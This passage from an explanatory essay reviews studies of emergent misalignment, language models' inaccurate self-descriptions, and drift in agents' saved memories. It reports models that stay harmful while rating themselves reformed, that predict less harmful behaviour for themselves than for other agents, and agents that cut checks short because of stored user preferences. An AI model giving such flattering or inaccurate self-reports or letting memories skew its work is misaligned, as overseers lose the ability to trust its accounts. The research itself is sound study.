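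A model has more trouble reporting traits that come from training, because it can't read its old training data. But researchers have found that a model trained to make risky decisions can describe itself as a risk-taker without being trained to describe itself. *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs* (2025) reports that a very small change to the weights is enough to produce such self-descriptions.

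In *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*, Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff (2026) tested whether models' descriptions of themselves change when training adds a trait and then removes it. They trained three sizes of GPT-4.1 on wrong answers to trivia questions, which made the models harmful in unrelated ways, then retrained them on the correct answers. At each stage, they measured how harmful the models' answers were and asked them to rate themselves, for example as good or evil. The table gives averages over the three sizes, from 0 (harmless) to 1 (harmful).

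| | Before | After wrong answers | After correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmfulness of answers | 0.07 | 0.71 | 0.43 |
| Self-rating | 0.04 | 0.62 | 0.14 |

Across these models and others trained on insecure computer code, harmfulness and self-ratings had a correlation of 0.79. But the self-ratings recovered much more than the behaviour did. The largest model became nearly harmless again, while the two smaller ones rated themselves as mostly reformed but continued to give harmful answers. If people were like this, their own judgement would be a poor guide to whether they had recovered from a bad period.

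The correlation also has a simpler possible explanation. Training that makes a model give nasty answers to all kinds of questions may make it give a nasty answer to "are you good or evil?" as well. The self-rating would then be another effect of the change, and wouldn't require the model to know that it had changed.

In a stricter test, Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, asked 12 models to predict how often they would do things such as give up a correct answer when a user disagreed, in many different situations, and compared the predictions with what the models did. The average correlation was 0.04. It rose to 0.24 when the models saw the exact test questions, but their predictions about "capable AI agents in general" matched their own behaviour just as well, at 0.28. Other models' predictions about themselves matched a model's behaviour better than its own predictions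 did. Models also predicted that they would behave harmfully less often than AI agents in general. More capable models were no better at identifying what was distinctive about their own behaviour.

The two results are compatible. Vaugrante and colleagues compared versions of a model before and after a drastic change, whereas Blandfort and Pawar asked about differences between situations. A model's self-reports might reflect that it has become much nastier overall without identifying the situations where this happens. The generic answers also resemble people's accounts of their growth during the pandemic, which agreed with each other much better than with the questionnaires.

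Blandfort and Pawar also trained models on records of the models' own behaviour. This could help the models predict the recorded behaviour better, but the training also changed that behaviour, so the models were partly describing how they had behaved before it. An outdated self-description could help an agent notice drift, as a lagging memory does in the toy model, but only if the agent compares it with its present behaviour, and in this study the researchers made that comparison rather than the models.

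### Agents that remember

When software saves notes from one task and adds them to the next, clearing the context no longer removes everything. In *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents*, Dabas, Jeong and colleagues (2026) tested whether saved preferences affect work where they don't belong. For example, an agent that remembers its user as impatient might cut short a check that ought to be thorough. In 105 scenarios, such memories worsened the agents' choice of settings at rates between 0.38 and 0.83, depending on the model, compared with 0.05 to 0.12 for neutral memories. The problem affected all eight models, and neither instructions to the agent nor filters for irrelevant memories fully solved it.

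The preferences belonged to the users, and the scenarios tested the effect of existing memories, not whether that effect grows. The result still bears on consistency, since these agents carried a preference into the wrong setting merely because it was in their notes, whereas the loan officer's attitude at work could spread to her home life because she wanted her judgements to agree.

Notes can also change as software rewrites them. *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* (2026) describes how repeated summarising could alter the strength of a preference, though it proposes a framework and doesn't measure how often this happens. Suppose a note says that a user slightly prefers trains to planes for short journeys. The next summary leaves out "slightly", the one after that leaves out "for short journeys", and eventually the agent books a train across a continent. Each summary looks like a fair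 version of the last, but the proposed measure of drift would catch the change because it compares the current notes with a fixed reference record. Atif and colleagues' characters also had regularly updated summaries and mostly didn't drift, but six conversations may be too few for such errors to build up.

### How far the comparison goes

People have no exact equivalent of the division between weights and context. Whatever the loan officer reads or does at work may leave a lasting trace, and nobody can clear her memory of the day to see what remains. A deployed model's weights normally stay fixed while it works, so it can repeat an act a thousand times in one task and start the next with no more of a habit than before, unless someone saves the record or trains the model on it.

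The agents in the trading and coding experiments also began to lose their goals minutes after receiving them. This may be more like forgetting why one came into a room than ceasing to care about one's children. The fine-tuning studies are closer to value drift because the changes last. But fine-tuning data often leans one way, as WildChat and Alpaca did, and there are no friends or relatives to push back during training. A person's daily influences are usually more mixed, so a similar number of small steps might change a person much less.

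Models' reports about themselves need careful interpretation because models learn to talk about themselves largely from human-written text and from training that rewards certain answers. When a model gives a flattering or generic account of its own behaviour, it may have copied the habit from people. If so, the resemblance is only weak evidence that people and models fail to notice change for the same reasons.
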